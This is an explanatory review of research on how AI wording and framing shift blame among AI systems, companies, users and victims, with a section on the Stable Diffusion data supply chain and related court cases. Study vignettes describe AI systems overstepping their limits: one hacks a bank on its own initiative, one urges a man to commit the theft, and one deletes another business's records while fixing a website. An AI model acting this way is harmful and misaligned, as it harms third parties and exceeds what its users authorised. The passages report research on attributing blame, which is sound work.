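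In the version with the AI as the agent, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on what it "knew", and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other version, the company had designed Dr. A.I. to give good advice from the company's data, and "a recommendation" for the cure "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, each on a scale from 1 to 100. They also rated their own experience with AI.

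Using statistical models, Petersen and Almor found that students blamed the company less when the AI was the agent (p = 0.036, the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect). The wording increased blame for the AI only among students with little experience of AI (p = 0.032 for the difference between less and more experienced students). Petersen and Almor conclude that familiarity with AI protects people from the wording's effect on blame for the AI, but not from its effect on blame for the company, so even experienced readers may blame a company too little.

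The average ratings barely show any of this.

| Average responsibility (1 to 100) | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The company's average rating was slightly higher with the AI as the agent, the opposite of the models' result. Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor guide here because the ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, so they reasonably used models that treat the ratings as ordinal. Still, a finding that depends on the choice of model needs confirmation in a new sample, especially when the p-values are only just below 0.05.

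The models' results for the company are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of them. The coefficient for the wording is negative, and the coefficient for its interaction with experience (how much the effect of the wording changes as experience grows) is positive. Opposite signs normally mean that an effect shrinks as experience grows and may then reverse. But the paper reports that all participants blamed the company less, and that the effect was stronger for the more experienced. If the models used the same coding for the company as for the AI, inexperienced students may have blamed the company more when the wording made the AI the agent, and experienced students less. That would also fit the nearly equal averages. The data are public, so readers could check this.

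The sample was also too small to reliably detect an effect of the size seen in the crash reports. With groups of 57 and 65, a simple comparison of averages has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, or roughly 12 points on this scale. The effect in the German crash study was less than half as large. Petersen and Almor did no power calculation beforehand because they didn't know how large an effect to expect. Instead, they checked that their estimate of the effect on blame for the AI had stabilised by the time they stopped collecting data.

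A separate abstract, Petersen's *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing*, reports the same pattern from a rating task, alongside a study of readers' eye movements. It gives no figures, and its rating task may be the one in the earlier abstract.

### Edited explainers and forced rankings

Hou and colleagues ran a much larger test between January and May 2026, with Americans who had no background in computing. After they dropped people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained. Each read a packet of seven to eight pages adapted from three published articles. Four packets explained either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plain wording. To make the plain versions, the researchers replaced verbs, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, or described the AI as a tool people use instead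 of as the doer. A fifth packet, which 97 participants read, contained unedited warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

Before and after reading, participants ranked three parties by responsibility in six short scenarios: the user, the "developer or deployer", and the AI system itself. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about allergies. In another, a student copied a wrong answer from an AI system into his homework. On average, participants considered the user the most responsible, followed by the developer or deployer, and then the AI. They also answered questions about AI in general, such as whether it would replace doctors and whether testing could make it safe.

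Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For example, a fair coin lands heads exactly five times in ten tosses about 24.6 per cent of the time, and a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time does so about 2.6 per cent of the time. Five heads in ten tosses is therefore about nine times as likely with the fair coin, which gives a Bayes factor of about 9 in its favour. Someone who had thought the two coins equally likely should now put the probability that the coin is fair at about 90 per cent. By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong, and one between a third and 3 is inconclusive. Because the method compares hypotheses, it can provide evidence that wording has no effect, while an ordinary significance test can only fail to find an effect.

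Across both technologies, the Bayes factors in favour of no effect were 6.7 for the user's rank, 6.4 for the developer or deployer's and 7.3 for the AI's. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, whether AI would match human teachers. When Hou and colleagues analysed the two technologies separately, they had less data for each comparison, and more results were inconclusive.

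A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. For the rankings, Hou and colleagues assumed that a typical effect would be about a quarter of a place. Each participant's score is an average over six scenarios, so a shift of this size means moving a party by one place in one or two of them. When they halved the assumed effect, the Bayes factors for the developer or deployer fell to 2.6 for language models and 2.0 for recommendation systems, both inconclusive. The rankings are therefore decent evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

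The researchers included the alarming packet to show that people can change their minds in a single session. Readers did become more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (37). But the evidence favoured no change in the rankings of the user (Bayes factor of 4.8 for no change) and of the developer or deployer (3.3), and was inconclusive for the AI. No text in the study changed the responsibility rankings, so it is unclear whether they can detect a change in opinion. A packet about runaway AI may be irrelevant to who is at fault for a restaurant's chatbot. To test the rankings, the researchers would have needed a text that should change them, such as a report of a developer ignoring known faults.

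The test of the alarming packet also compared the same readers before and after, but the second survey used new questions on some subjects, including new scenarios for the rankings. Agreement with claims about losing control over AI fell in every group, probably because the later claims were more extreme. It fell by 0.14 points among readers of the alarming packet and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups. The packet may therefore have increased readers' fear of losing control, although the comparison within the group did not show it. The new scenarios could have hidden a shift in the rankings in the same way.

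The list of parties also limits the results. "Developer or deployer" was a single option, so the wording could have shifted blame from the company that trained a model to the restaurant that used it without changing any ranking.

Hou and colleagues conclude that readers respond more to content than to style, which agrees with the much larger effect of added facts in the German crash study. They also cite an experiment reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, a 2024 paper by Inie, Bender and others, which found that human-like descriptions of AI products did not make people trust them more overall. This result supports the view that wording has limited power, but it concerns trust in a product rather than blame for a harm.

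### Why the studies may disagree

The simplest explanation is that the South Carolina result is a chance finding from a small sample. But readers had different tasks in the two studies, so both results could be right.

The South Carolina students judged the same event that the wording described. Hou's participants read general explainers, then judged unrelated incidents that the survey described to everybody in the same words, often with the AI as the doer, as when a chatbot "gives incorrect information". Hou and colleagues were testing whether human-like descriptions change people's general picture of AI enough to affect later judgments. The fire, crash and police experiments tested whether wording affects judgments of the event it describes, and found that it does, at least in English and German. A newspaper reader who sees "AI denied the claim" is in the same position as the South Carolina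 students, so we can infer little from Hou's results about how that reader views the insurer.

The results also depend on whether a study asks readers to rate each party's blame or rank the parties. A reader who gives a company 90 points out of 100 after one version of a report and 60 after another may still rank it first both times, so only the ratings would record the change. But readers can raise their ratings of every party at once, whereas a ranking forces them to choose between parties, as a court or an insurer often must.

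Readers' experience is a less convincing explanation. Petersen and Almor cite two studies suggesting that it matters, in which factory workers saw a robot as more human when the text called it Paul and said it waited patiently, but technology students did not. The South Carolina students had little experience of AI, with a median self-rating of 10 out of 100, while 74 per cent of Hou's participants used AI systems at least occasionally. That might explain why Hou's participants did not blame the AI more, but not why they did not blame the developer less, because Petersen and Almor report that the reduction in blame for the developer was stronger among more experienced readers.

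Both studies measured the effect of a single reading, whereas the public has read about AI for years. Small effects might build up, and readers might spread the wording themselves, as those who retold the police story did. Participants in Hou's study also wrote a description of a chatbot conversation. For language models, the human-like packets did not lead to more human-like descriptions than the plain packets did (a Bayes factor of 18 for no difference). But participants were describing a new picture, and people may copy a story's wording more readily when they retell it.

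### A test that could settle it

A better experiment would give readers a story about a harm in which several parties, such as the dataset curator, the model developer, the deployer and the user, each made a known decision. All versions would contain the same facts, but one would present the AI as the doer, another would present the deployer as the doer, and a third would leave the doer out. Both AI experiments combined anthropomorphism with agentive framing. To separate their effects, this experiment would also show some readers human-like verbs and others plain ones.

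Readers would rate each party's blame separately, so that the researchers could see any shift from developer to deployer, and then divide a fixed sum of compensation among the parties. One more version would add a fact that should increase blame, such as that the developer had ignored a warning from its own testers. If the ratings still did not change, the researchers would know their measure was faulty. They would need about 400 readers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the German crash study.

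Testing the effect of repeated exposure would take longer. For several months, researchers could send one group a weekly news digest that describes the AI as acting, and another group a version that describes the companies as acting. They could then ask both groups about a new incident described in the same words. The comparison would be imperfect because people who follow the news have been reading the usual wording since at least the launch of ChatGPT.

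## When people blame the AI itself, who ends up with the cost?

The experiments on wording measured how much readers blame an AI, a company or a victim. But an AI can't be liable, so a victim can't collect money from it. Jurors who think the AI was partly at fault have to assign its share of the blame to someone else, and their choice affects how much the victim receives.

Verdicts don't show who jurors blame when they can't blame the AI, since no court asks jurors how much fault they would have given it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, therefore asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault twice, first with the AI as an option and then without it. They call it blame leakage when blame first given to the AI moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

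### Dividing the fault with and without the AI

Each mock juror judged two of four invented cases. In all four, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used the AI and the company that developed and deployed it. In one case, an author emailed his unpublished novel to friends, and one of them, an editor, uploaded it to a chatbot for feedback. The company trained its model on users' uploads unless they opted out. Other people later got the chatbot to reproduce long excerpts and posted them online, and the publisher cancelled the author's contract. In another case, two neighbours' businesses shared a server. One neighbour gave an AI system the password and asked it to fix his slow website, and the system deleted the other neighbour's records to free up space. The other two cases involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and a dieter whose kidneys were harmed after he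 followed a friend's advice to fast.

Participants first learned to count something as fault only if it showed a lack of care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and a reasonable observer could have foreseen the harm. Of the 190 who passed a reading check on both their cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The 190 blamed the AI in 40 per cent of judgments on the novel and 37 per cent of those on the server, where the company's product had helped to cause the harm. They blamed it in 16 per cent of judgments on the kidnapping and 10 per cent of those on the diet, where the evidence did not show that the product had helped to cause the harm.

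Jurors who blamed the AI differed on how it related to the company. One gave the AI 65 points out of 100 for deleting the records and gave the company no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This fits Nissenbaum's idea of the computer as scapegoat. Another gave the AI 20 points for reproducing the novel but added that "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

Three jurors happened to divide the fault for the leaked novel identically, giving 10 points to the novel's author, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100 points again among the other three parties. The table shows what the author could collect under each juror's second division if each defendant owed only its own share (proportionate liability) and the author's share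 were deducted from the total.

| Second allocation (victim / deployer / user) | Where the AI's 15 points went | Author collects if both defendants pay | Author collects if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | All to the deployer | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | To all three, in proportion to their existing shares | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | To the victim, who gained 15 points; the user also gained 10 and the deployer lost 10 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

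The third juror's answer costs the author $15,000 more than the first juror's, or $25,000 more if the user can't pay. It leaves him with the same total as if the AI's share had gone unpaid. Some American courts still apply contributory negligence, which bars a victim with any fault from recovering anything, and there all three answers would leave him with nothing.

The second juror explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". They had only rescaled the remaining shares to add up to 100, which turns 10, 40 and 35 into about 12, 47 and 41. Whether this counts as leakage depends on where one thinks the AI's 15 points should have gone, so Nguyen and colleagues report two figures. If the deployer should have taken all of them, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault (73 per cent). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim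 alone in 23 and to both in 17. If rescaling is acceptable, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent). The second count excludes two judgments that had given the AI all 100 points, because they left nothing to rescale.

The case for the stricter standard rests partly on a comparison with employees. In the Pennsylvania case Spencer v. Johnson (2021), a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues present this argument without committing to it. Rescaling also has legal support, since American courts usually use it to divide the share of a defendant who can't pay. The 73 per cent is therefore a fair measure of how often a deployer would pay less than if it answered fully for its product, though the 27 per cent better measures how often jurors came to see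 the victim or user as relatively more at fault.

Both percentages apply only to jurors who had blamed the AI. As a share of all 389 judgments that passed the reading check, they come to about 18 and 7 per cent. Some jurors would have changed their numbers on a second try whatever the researchers told them, even though they could see their earlier answers. Comparing the jurors who had blamed the AI with those who gave it nothing the first time would show how much of the change came from second thoughts.

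Seeing AI as humanlike barely predicted blaming it. At the end, participants rated how far the AI systems they use can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. The correlations between these ratings and how much fault they had assigned to the AI were only 0.12 and 0.11, and neither differed reliably from zero. The link could be stronger for the AI systems in the stories, which participants did not rate. Two-thirds of participants also gave the lowest possible score on both questions about feelings, which left little variation that could correlate with blame.

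Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording, so their experiment can't show whether agentive framing leads jurors to blame the AI in the first place. The server story describes the AI as an agent that "assumed" old data was irrelevant and deleted it. In the kidnapping story, the AI is one of several tools that a fan used to imitate a woman's voice. Jurors blamed the AI more often in the server story, but the facts of the two cases also differed. The company was both developer and deployer in every story, so jurors could not shift blame between the two roles.

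### Whoever chose to hack the bank

Several jurors blamed the AI because it had acted without asking anyone. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado varied this independence in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a set of five online studies with British and American participants. Each study involved a man called Henry Brown, a widely used AI system and the theft of millions of dollars from a bank. Participants rated how far each party had caused the loss, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen it. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so participants could blame one party more without blaming another less.

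| What happened | Average blame for Brown | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asked the AI to make money quickly, and it chose to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided by itself that it wanted money, and hacked the bank | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told Brown to hack the bank, and he did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked Brown to make money quickly, and he chose to hack the bank | 94 | 26 |

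Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the harmful means. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference, as the second and third rows show. When one party ordered the other to hack, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or obeyed it. For obeying the same order, they gave the AI 47 points of blame and Brown 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse.

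The stories varied the wording as well as the facts. When Brown made only a vague request, participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the bank. A writer could have described the same events as the developer's product breaking into bank accounts in response to an ordinary request. Nobody knows how much of the AI's 74 points came from the event and how much from this description of it.

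Brown still received about 50 points when he had asked for nothing illegal. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports a similar result for driverless cars. People held users responsible for crashes because they expected users to foresee what might happen, not because they thought users had more control over the driving. A user can therefore be blamed just for deciding to rely on a machine, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

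### Adding a developer, or dividing the machine

In Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, the story also described what the developer had done. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, Brown made his vague request and went grocery shopping, and the developer had not done enough security testing.

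Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, with averages of 78 and 82. In the version with the vague request, Brown's blame averaged 36, compared with 50 in the earlier study without a developer. The AI's averaged 68, compared with 74, a difference that was not statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human party reduces blame for the people in the story but not for the AI. But they tested whether Brown's ratings fell by more than the AI's and found no significant difference, so the evidence that the AI's blame held steady is weaker than the evidence that Brown's fell. In the version where Brown ordered the crime, naming the developer did not reduce his blame at all.

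The paper's main text repeats the fifth study's results where the fourth study's should be. The appendix contains the proper analysis of the fourth study. It consistently gives 25.08 as the rating of how well Brown could have foreseen the harm, while the summary table gives 28.05.

The fifth study left out the developer and described the AI as a language model, which planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When Brown made a vague request, participants rated how far he had caused the theft at 25.0, compared with 50.9 when the story described a single AI. His blame rating fell from 50 to 28. His actions were the same in both versions, and because the scales were separate, participants did not have to lower his ratings. Carro and Lagnado think people spread responsibility across the parts of the AI and so assign less to the human. When Brown ordered the hacking, dividing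 the AI made little difference.

They also report that the AI as a whole was rated as less of a cause once it was divided into two components (68.7 compared with 79.5). They describe 68.7 as the average of the two components, but it is identical to the language model's own rating. The average would be about 73.5, so the real drop was probably smaller than they state. This doesn't affect the figures for Brown.

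These results suggest that more precise descriptions of AI won't always help people see who is responsible. Describing the AI's technical parts gave participants more machinery to blame and halved Brown's causal rating. Describing what the developer had done gave them an organisation to blame, and in the story with the vague request they blamed it more than anyone else. A company that wants to avoid blame could therefore fare very differently depending on whether a description details the AI's components or the company's actions. Brown's lower rating may even have been fair, since he had not asked for a crime.

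Both comparisons use groups that Carro and Lagnado recruited for separate studies. Participants in the fourth and fifth studies, for example, were on average eight or nine years older than those in the second. Randomly assigning people to the versions with and without a developer would rule out such differences.

### Does blaming the machine let people off?

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, in which an AI rejected a woman's job application or gave hospital patients low priority. Participants blamed developers and users heavily in every version. Those who justified their judgment by pointing to the AI's own role blamed the AI about 1.8 points more on a scale from 0 to 6, and they also blamed the developer slightly more, by about 0.3 points.

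This seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues, but Lima's participants rated each party separately, while Nguyen's had to divide 100 points among them. Dividing points forces people to choose between parties, as ranking did in the wording experiments, but separate ratings do not.

Lima's results are also less uniform than the overall conclusion. In the second study, participants who mentioned neither the developer nor the user when explaining their judgment of the AI blamed the AI more and the developer and user less. People who think first of the machine may therefore be somewhat easier on the organisations. But these are associations between answers from the same participants, and Lima and colleagues did not assign anyone to blame the AI, so the results can't show that one answer caused the other.

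In the first study, some participants read that the AI had rejected the applicant because she was a woman. They blamed the developer and the employer more than participants who read a neutral reason did, but they did not blame the AI more. They apparently understood that a discriminatory rule is the fault of whoever built or used it.

Earlier studies disagreed on whether people judge machines or humans more harshly. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used stories based on publicised AI failures. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, participants who read about a moral violation thought worse of the AI's actions, but not of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Critics of blaming "the AI" fear this pattern.

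*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reported something close to the reverse. Participants read about cars in which a human and a machine share control, one driving and the other monitoring, and a pedestrian dies because neither acts. In the first two studies, they rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on 100-point scales of blame and causal responsibility. A fully automated car scored 76, but the same machine scored 60 when it made the same mistake with a human monitor. A manufacturer that requires a human to supervise its system may therefore attract less blame when the system fails.

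The size of this effect is uncertain. When Awad and Levine repeated the test with stories that looked like newspaper articles and a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap between human and machine shrank to under 3 points, which was still statistically significant but which a jury would hardly notice. They also combined ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it, so we can't tell from their figures whether people who blame a car go on to blame its maker. The first two studies date from 2017, when few participants would have used AI systems like today's.

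However, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), by Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado, found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers. It shares an author with the study that found less blame. Reviewers also sometimes describe the same study differently. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, compared a human, a corporation and a robot that made the same decision. Nguyen and colleagues describe the blame for the three as relatively similar, while Carro and Lagnado say that the robot received less. Both descriptions could be accurate if the difference was small.

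The evidence also conflicts on how seeing a humanlike mind in an AI affects blame. According to Carro and Lagnado, Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) found that people who attribute a mind to an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no such link, perhaps because they measured how people see the chatbots in their daily lives. Settling the question would take a study that measures how people see the AI that did the harm.

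People may also blame one party and expect another to pay. Cha and Lima (2023), in *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, found that people considered both users and developers legally responsible, and expected developers to pay higher damages. Someone could think an AI behaved badly, blame its user for trusting it, and still want the developer to pay.

### From survey answers to verdicts

In an American trial, the jury usually decides each party's percentage of fault and the judge turns the percentages into money. Under some of the rules that judges apply, a small change in percentage can greatly change the amount owed. One rule denies any compensation to a victim with half or more of the fault, and another makes a defendant with at least 51 per cent liable for everything the victim can recover. Jurors who knew this might adjust their findings to help the victim.

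Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a third phase. They taught most participants one such rule and the others only rules without a threshold. Everyone then divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe. Jurors moved across the threshold in 10 of 258 judgments, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 judgments crossed the same thresholds.

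The few who crossed the threshold did not mention money. One raised the deployer's share for the leaked novel from 10 per cent to exactly 51, assuming the company had led the user to think the data would be safe, though the story never said so. Another lowered a victim's share from 50 per cent to 49 and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the rarity of such cases supports changing the law. They would make deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect from whichever had money. After the third juror's answer about the novel, the author could then collect $75,000 from the company instead of $30,000, even if the editor had nothing. He would still bear the $15,000 that the juror had shifted to him. In the 23 judgments where blame leaked only to the victim,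 the change would not affect the leak.

The evidence that jurors would not abuse the rule is not strong enough to support the argument. Together, the threshold rules raised the share of findings for the victim by about 4 percentage points, with a plausible range from nearly 0 to 8. For the 51 per cent rule alone, the data are compatible with an increase of almost 15 points. The researchers did not tell participants who could afford to pay, and courts normally do not tell jurors either, but real jurors can guess that an AI company has more money than a neighbour with a restaurant.

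Real juries sometimes seem to respond to these rules. Eli Best and John Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 per cent in states where a victim above that line recovers nothing. The states may differ in other ways, so the rule may not be the cause. Valerie Hans reported in *Business on Trial* (2000) that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people. In an AI case, the higher standard would move the AI's share of the blame towards the deployer, while suspicion of the victim would move it towards the victim.

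A vignette, the short invented story these studies use, also settles facts that lawyers would dispute. Nguyen's participants read that forensic experts had established how the novel leaked. In a trial, the company might deny that its model had memorised the text, and might spend days on the author's failure to send a protected link. Jurors would hear witnesses and deliberate together, while the participants decided alone. The participants all had a university degree and had completed at least 100 earlier online studies, so they were not typical jurors.

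The first phase may also have created some of the blame that was later redistributed, because it listed the AI beside the victim, the deployer and the user and asked for a percentage for each. A juror whose form never mentioned the AI might give the deployer the full share from the start, leaving no 15 points to redistribute. Half the participants could have skipped the first phase to test this.

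Awad and Levine note that their experiments left out the emotional details, opinion columns and views of community leaders that people encounter after a real crash. They add that, in research on hypothetical stories, people make the largest errors when predicting their own conduct and smaller ones when judging others, as jurors do. However, none of these studies tested the judges who decide most civil claims outside the United States, or the insurers and lawyers who settle many claims before anyone assigns a percentage of fault.

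## Who answers for the data: the crawler, the curator or the developer?

The mock jurors could blame a victim, a user, a company and an AI, but they weren't asked about the people who had collected the training data. News reports seldom mention those people either. The phrase "the AI was trained on it" combines the decisions to copy the material, to select from it and to train a model on the selection. Enough is public about Stable Diffusion to identify who made each decision.

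### From a copy of the web to an image generator

Common Crawl, a small American non-profit, has copied web pages in bulk since 2008 and gives the copies away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, put the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes). The archive still holds only a small part of the web, and Common Crawl's main crawl engineer called the claim that it contains everything "absolutely not true".

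In his conference paper *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack found that Common Crawl's software favours sites that many other sites link to, so it is less likely to copy the pages of communities with a small presence online. Staff deliberately leave hate speech in the archive because some researchers want to study it. That suits an archive with many uses, but Baack thinks it fits badly with building trustworthy AI. Developers used the archive anyway, and more than 80 per cent of the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 came from a filtered version of it. Baack found little sign that developers have thought about what this implies.

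Common Crawl has long left questions about how its data is used to the people using it. Dallas Card, who has written about the organisation's funding, quotes its terms of use from 2011, when it began to release data. They told people not to break the law with the data, for example by violating others' intellectual property. Common Crawl now states that its data has been a primary source for many language models, "typically after filtering and processing by third parties". Baack, posting as tootbaack, gave a fairer version of the same defence, saying that the founders wanted everyone to have data that only companies like Google had, and that supplying AI developers was never the main goal.

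Publishers have been more critical. The encyclopedia entry *Common Crawl Foundation* lists a November 2025 investigation by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic, which accused the organisation in its headline of "quietly funneling paywalled articles" to AI developers. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, published a reply the same day, maintaining that the crawler collects only publicly accessible pages.

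In the second half of 2021, LAION, a German non-profit association, built a dataset from image addresses and descriptions collected by Common Crawl, an American organization. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice that explains how. LAION downloaded the images, used software to check each one against its description, and dropped the poor matches. It then published the addresses and descriptions of the remaining 5.85 billion images, without the images themselves, as LAION-5B. The software was CLIP, a model trained by OpenAI, so OpenAI influenced which images stayed in even though it had no part in the project. But LAION chose CLIP and decided how close a match had to be.

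When the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in LAION's dataset and asked for their removal, LAION replied that it only kept a database of links, a reply quoted in PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). This was true of the published dataset, but LAION did not mention that it had downloaded the pictures to make it. LAION had also advised people not to build finished products on LAION-5B, because research on the safety of models trained on it was still under way.

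Researchers at the University of Munich and the company Runway trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, using computing power from Stability AI. They chose parts of LAION's collection, including one of pictures that a program predicted people would find attractive. LAION had published only links, so they had to download the pictures again. They warned in their documentation that the dataset contained adult material and was unfit for use in products without further safety measures. Stability AI then put the model into its own website, DreamStudio, and the art site DeviantArt built a generator on it.

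Each party had warned the next and could point to that warning. Claimants have mostly pursued the parties at the product end of the supply chain. In a California lawsuit from July 2026, a car photography company accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

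### The illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, published a check of the dataset, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He reported more than 3,200 entries, roughly one in 1.8 million, that he suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside bodies confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). Despite their small share, the Stanford group thought the images probably helped AI tools to produce harmful pictures, and repeated the abuse of victims who appeared more than once.

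LAION took its datasets offline and said that it had "zero tolerance" for illegal content. Stability AI said that filters remove unsafe content before it reaches the models, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Stanford Internet Observatory finds 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse material* (2023). In an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) carried, the company also said it had not released the older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford considered the most popular for explicit images. Thiel blamed the developers, saying competition had led many to rush their projects to market.

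The curator had received an earlier warning. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, somebody posted a notice in August 2022 on Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, about an entry whose caption seemed to describe child abuse. An engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied seven months later, in March 2023, that the link was dead but that the team had removed the entry anyway. The notice apparently did not lead to a search for other such entries. Thiel's study led to the withdrawal of the whole dataset almost at once. He had far more evidence, so publicity may not explain all of the difference in response.

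Withdrawing the dataset did not affect copies already downloaded or models already trained. Eight months later, LAION released a version without thousands of the links, after working with Stanford and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and the UK. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the improvements but wanted distributors to withdraw the "tainted models" too. That same week, Runway removed the older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, calling this a planned retirement of unmaintained research models.

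A sentence such as "AI was trained on abuse images" therefore covers several problems with different remedies. LAION could delete its links, the websites that held the pictures could delete the pictures themselves, and only a model's developers and hosts could withdraw it. The people who posted the pictures had committed a crime before anyone trained a model on them.

### Does non-profit collection launder the data?

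The blogger Andy Baio described this division of labour more harshly in his 2022 essay *AI Data Laundering*. He argued that companies let universities and non-profits gather data and train models, then use the results commercially. In a passage that Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022) quotes, he said this lets corporations "avoid accountability and potential legal liability", because infringement is harder to prove when the collection and training happened in a non-commercial setting.

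Stable Diffusion fits the description well. A non-profit assembled the data, university researchers did much of the development, and a company paid for computing and sold access. Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION has tested part of the legal question of whether this arrangement protects the company from liability.

German copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. Anybody may use the general exception unless the rights holder has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The other exception covers research organisations that pursue non-commercial purposes, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

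Kneschke objected to the copy LAION made when it downloaded a preview of his photograph from a picture agency's website, which prohibited access by automated programs. According to the law firm Freshfields, LAION argued that the copy was temporary, that it served data mining and that Kneschke had implicitly consented. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the research exception. In December 2025 the appeal court upheld the result, applying both that exception and the general one for data mining. It agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but held that comparing the picture with its description was data mining. It also found that Kneschke hadn't shown that the website's prohibition, written in ordinary English, was machine-readable in 2021.

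The appeal court also addressed Baio's concern without naming him. Companies can use LAION's dataset, but the judges thought this was inherent in publishing research openly and did not make the research commercial. German law does exclude an organisation from the research exception if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Kneschke had pointed to LAION's ties with Stability AI, but the Regional Court found that he had not shown that both conditions were met.

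These rulings protect LAION but don't automatically protect a company that trains on its links. The company has to download the pictures itself, and since it is not a research organisation, it has to respect machine-readable opt-outs. So Baio's argument is strong on labour but weaker on liability. LAION saved developers the work of finding and describing billions of pictures, but a developer still has to justify its own copies. The non-profit route matters more with Common Crawl, which passes on the copied text itself. A publisher can block its crawler today, but that doesn't remove the pages Common Crawl copied ten years ago.

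Both non-profits can also reasonably reply to Baio that, without free datasets, only the richest companies could train large models, and outsiders could not inspect what those companies had used.

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained a model on it. According to AFP, as carried in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, he also said the court might have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice will announce its decision on 17 December.

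### Courts that judge each copy separately

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, in June 2025, the US judge William Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic had acquired books and how it had used them for training. Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books, had downloaded millions of pirated ones, and had trained its Claude models on books from both sources. Alsup decided that the scanning and the training were fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Some of the pirated books came from Books3, a dataset that somebody else had assembled, but this did not excuse Anthropic.

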